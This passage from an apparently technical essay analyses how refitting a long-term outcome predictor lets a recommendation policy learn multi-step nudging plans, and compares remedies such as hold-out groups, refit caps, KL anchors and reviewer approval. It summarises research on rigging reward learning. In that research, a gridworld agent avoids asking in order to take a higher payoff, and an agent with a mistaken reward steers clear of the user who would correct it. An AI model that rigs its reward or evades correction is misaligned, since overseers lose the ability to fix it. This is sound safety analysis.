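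total cost = n × cost per held-out person + (N − n) × cost per other person

The second loss per person falls as n grows, because more data make the predictor more accurate. Suppose that a company has a million users, that each held-out user loses 1 session, and that everyone else loses 100/n sessions each because of errors in the predictor. The total loss is smallest, at 19,900 sessions, when about 10,000 users are held out. With a group of 1,000 or 100,000, the loss is about 100,900. For a company with 100 million users, the best group size is about 100,000, so the share of users held out falls from 1% to 0.1%.

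Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that, for large populations, a hold-out is better than never updating the score or updating it on everyone, assuming that risks drift over time and that inaccurate scores lead to worse treatment. If the population is 1,000 times larger, total harm rises at least 1,000-fold under either alternative, but only about 100-fold with a hold-out and suitably frequent updates. A predictor of 90-day outcomes can't be updated frequently enough to get the full benefit.

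Their proof also assumes that the right target is the risk under ordinary practice. That would be the wrong target for a company that wants as many sessions as possible. After two ordinary refits, a nudge at stage 0 scores 17, which is exactly what the new policy will achieve, while refitting on the held-out group gives 9. The hold-out, which removes a bias in the medical case, here keeps a true fact about the new policy out of the reward by design. If all users start at stage 0, the company loses 7 sessions per user as a result.

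The held-out group needs some random actions too. If 5% of 10,000 users start at stage 2, a nudge rate of 1% produces only about five nudges there. Raising the rate to 20% produces about 100 but also changes what the reference policy does later. A nudge at stage 1 would then score 10.8, and the policy would learn to make it. Developers can avoid this by randomizing just one action per user and serving from then on. They could then nudge half of the 500 users at stage 2 without changing any score.

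Separating the groups is also difficult. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that doctors may learn how a score behaves and apply what they learned to patients without scores, and suggest assigning different doctors to the two groups. On a platform, podcasters or video makers may adapt to the policy that serves most users, which also changes what the held-out users see. The reference policy may need new data to handle new shows. If those data come from users outside the held-out group, it gradually stops being the old policy.

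### States that only the new policy reaches

Refitting on a held-out group can't correct a predictor's errors about situations that the reference policy never creates. If daily notifications get people to open an app often without liking it, the held-out group contains almost nobody like them, so the predictor keeps scoring them highly after each refit.

A possible remedy is to let the new policy bring users to such a state and then hand a random sample of them to the reference policy. The developers randomize one action at the handover, let the reference policy make every later decision, and record the outcome from that point on. They can use these records to estimate what the app is worth to people who opened it because of notifications. The estimates are still of Q under the reference policy, so the scores in the three-stage example remain 9, 9 and 19, and developers would get the correction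 without the longer plan.

This works only if the predictor's input includes everything relevant about the user's past. If a month of notifications has annoyed users and the input leaves this out, the predictor will attribute their annoyance to the actions taken after the handover. Users also have to put up with a change of service, and the company still has to wait 90 days for each result.

The handover resembles Krueger and colleagues' context swapping but needs only one old policy. Context swapping requires more learners than there are steps between selections, so a company that swapped versions daily and selected among them every 90 days would need at least 91. Neither Krueger and colleagues nor Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues tested a handover to a reference policy.

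### A limited number of refits

Developers could instead refit on the new policy's outcomes a fixed number of times and then stop. But k refits can optimize more than k + 1 decisions together. The cap limits the length of a plan only if no step improves the outcome until the policy has learned to take the next one, in which case the plan can grow by at most one step per round.

In the three-stage example, capping refits at one keeps the plan from reaching stage 0 if random nudges are rare, but not if the reference policy nudges a fifth of the time. To choose a safe cap, developers would need to know how many steps the shortest harmful plan has and how many of those steps the old policy already takes fairly often.

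They would also have to count how many times outcomes from a newly improved policy have entered the predictor's data, rather than how many times the predictor has been retrained. Meta's 84 retrainings would exceed any reasonable cap, although they may have added no planning at all. A product team can also get around the cap by keeping whichever version has the best long-term retention.

Once the cap is reached, the predictor starts to go out of date. One solution is to combine the cap with a hold-out. For example, after one refit the developers could keep a group of users on π₁, the policy that nudges only at stage 2, and use only this group for later refits. The scores would then stay at 9, 18 and 19 unless the world changes, so the developers could refit as often as accuracy requires. The plan would get longer only if they decided to move the held-out group to a newer policy.

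### Fixed and moving anchors

When training penalizes a policy for moving away from an anchor, the anchor can be the original policy in every round or the policy from the previous round. With a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best new policy satisfies

odds of nudging = anchor's odds × exp(h × advantage of nudging over serving)

where h is small when the penalty is strong. At stage 2 the advantage is 9. With h = 0.1, one round multiplies the odds by about 2.5, which raises the chance of a nudge from 1% to 2.4%. With a fixed anchor, the chance remains at 2.4% however often the developers repeat the training. With a moving anchor, the odds are multiplied by 2.5 again in each round, and the chance passes 50% in the sixth.

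The table shows what happens if the developers also refit the predictor after every round. The results assume exact scores, a reference policy that nudges 1% of the time, and no other exploration.

| Penalty | Anchor | Rounds | Nudge at stage 0 | Nudge at stage 1 | Nudge at stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (h = 0.1) | Fixed | Any number from 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Strong (h = 0.1) | Moving | 25 | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
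| Weak (h = 1) | Fixed | Any number from 3 | 88% | 96% | 99% |

With a strong penalty and a fixed anchor, about two users in a million get all three nudges, compared with one in a million under the reference policy. With a moving anchor, the same penalty delays the plan but doesn't prevent it. The last row shows that a fixed anchor isn't enough if the penalty is weak. The penalty only limits how much a given advantage can change the policy, so the policy will still learn a long plan if the payoff is large enough.

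Two recent experiments support parts of this reasoning. In one, the AlpacaFarm study by Wolf and colleagues, some runs began each round from a blend of earlier policies and were penalized only for moving away from that starting point. They therefore drifted further from the original policy over the rounds, and they never matched the runs that returned to the original. The two sets of runs differed in both starting point and anchor (the policy the penalty is measured from), so the comparison doesn't isolate the anchor's effect. The study also used single answers, so it tests drift but not planning.

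Choi and colleagues tested four-stage chains of policies on simulated robots. The first policy stayed closer to the recorded actions than a single-stage policy did, but the last ended up farther away, the opposite of what the size of each step alone would suggest.

Meta's 8% limit on the predictor's share of an item's combined score is another kind of fixed anchor. If neither the prediction nor the auction score is negative, the chosen item's auction score is at least 92% of the highest one available. This remains true however many times the predictor is refit, as long as Meta enforces the limit. The limit restricts how much immediate auction score each decision can give up, but a plan could still consist of many decisions that each give up a few percent.

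### Refitting only part of the predictor

The most limited refit is recalibration, which corrects the general level of the scores:

new score = a + b × f₀(s, a)

with one intercept and one positive multiplier, b, fitted to recent outcomes. (The intercept is a plain number here and not an action.) If a rival reduces everyone's future sessions by a fifth, setting the intercept to 0 and b to 0.8 makes the forecasts right again. Recalibration can't change which action scores highest in any state, so a policy that simply maximizes the score doesn't change and the plan doesn't grow. For the same reason, recalibration can't help if the habit loses its value and serving becomes better than nudging at stage 2.

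Recalibration is no longer harmless when training combines the score with something else. Doubling b has the same effect as doubling h in the formula for the odds, so it weakens the anchor. Each time a policy raises outcomes and the developers recalibrate to match, the next policy could move further. They can prevent this by recalibrating only the forecasts they report, not the reward. Correcting each type of action separately is riskier, because the new policy's results can then raise the scores of all nudges relative to serving.

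Developers could also split the predictor into one part that estimates what an action does in the first week and another that estimates what a user in the resulting state is worth over 90 days. They would refit the first part on everyone's data and keep the second fixed. A nudge at stage 1 still leads to stage 2, which the fixed part values at 10, so the nudge still scores 9 after subtracting the 1 session it loses. If nudges become more annoying and lose 3 sessions instead of 1, the refit first part will reflect this within a week and the score will fall to 7.

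This arrangement is fast and doesn't need a held-out group for the short-term part. But the long-term part is fixed, so it would keep overrating people who open the app only because of notifications. A held-out group or a handover could keep that part up to date, but would require another 90-day wait. Neither Wolf and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues tested either kind of partial refit.

### Rewards that a policy can't influence

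Armstrong, Leike and two colleagues gave a general definition of what these designs aim for. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), they consider an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. The learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on the environment, and the agent's experience just supplies evidence about which environment it is in:

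P(reward function given history) = sum over environments of P(reward function given environment) × P(environment given history)

A weaker condition is that the process is unriggable, meaning that the agent's choice of policy cannot change the expected reward function.

Their example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker earns 10 and being a doctor earns 1. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, but the choice of parent still affects the result.

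Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small gridworld based on this story. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", but an agent treated both careers as equally likely to be right until it asked. It learned not to ask and went straight for the banker's money. It earned 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct reward. An agent with an uninfluenceable reward earned 0.9.

They also show how to make any such process uninfluenceable. In their example, the reward is written in an envelope. An agent can't influence what someone wrote an hour ago, but it can influence what someone will write in an hour. It also can't influence what that person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. A frozen predictor corresponds to the first case and an ordinary refit predictor to the second. A held-out group corresponds to the third, because it shows what would have happened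 without the new policy.

| Design | Is the reward uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|
| Frozen predictor | Yes |
| Refit on a held-out group | Yes, if the new policy doesn't affect that group |
| Refit after a handover | Yes, if the input includes everything relevant about the user's past |
| Limited number of refits | Not until the refits stop |
| Ordinary refits with a fixed or moving anchor | No |
| Recalibration | No, but the ranking of actions is |
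| Refit of the short-term part only | Yes, under the same condition as a handover |

These classifications apply the definition assuming enough data to make random errors negligible. They also don't depend on whether the reward is good, so a frozen predictor that overrates clickbait still counts as uninfluenceable.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when an agent would gain by tampering with the feedback that trains its reward. An agent has no reason to tamper if it judges all future events by its current reward function and ignores how later updates will change its behaviour. If it takes those changes into account, it may try to avoid being corrected. In the paper's example, an agent is mistakenly given a reward for collecting rocks instead of diamonds, and an agent that anticipates the effect of updates stays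 away from the user who would fix the mistake.

A policy trained myopically on one predictor at a time has no incentive to influence the next refit, but it still learns the three-nudge plan after two refits. Removing the incentive to tamper with the reward therefore doesn't stop refitting from extending the plan, because the longer plan comes from the data.

Everitt and colleagues also analyse a reward based on what would have happened under a fixed, safe policy. Their agent has to predict that outcome, whereas a company can observe it in a held-out group. They assume that the reward function doesn't itself affect the world, which would be false if the company also used the predictor's scores to set prices. They warn that such an agent may ignore a correction that nobody would have made under the safe policy. For example, if users write angry complaints after a third nudge, the data from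 the held-out group will contain almost no such complaints.

### People who approve each refit

A company could also require someone to approve each new predictor before it is used in training. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. A reviewer who approves refits after good quarters and rejects them after bad ones makes the reward depend on what the policy did, and in effect selects for long-term results.

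A rule fixed in advance leaves less room for this. The reviewer could compare each new score with the score from a held-out group. After one ordinary refit, a nudge at stage 1 scores 18 sessions, but only 9 in the held-out group, so the other 9 come from the new policy's later decisions. If the habit loses its value, both scores at stage 2 fall to 7, and the reviewer can accept the change as information about the world. Under the rule, the reviewer might reject any increase that doesn't also appear in the held-out group. But a company that applied the rule strictly could train on the held-out scores instead, so a reviewer is useful only for deciding which increases to allow when the held-out group doesn't share them.

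Those decisions are harder than they look, because the reviewer sees a plan one step at a time, starting with the last step. The first refit leads to a proposal to nudge users at stage 1, which brings 18 sessions instead of 10 and affects 5% of users. This change may be good by itself, but it also makes the first nudge, at stage 0, worthwhile in the next round. A reviewer who wants to stop the full plan therefore has to reject the change before any scores at stage 0 have moved.
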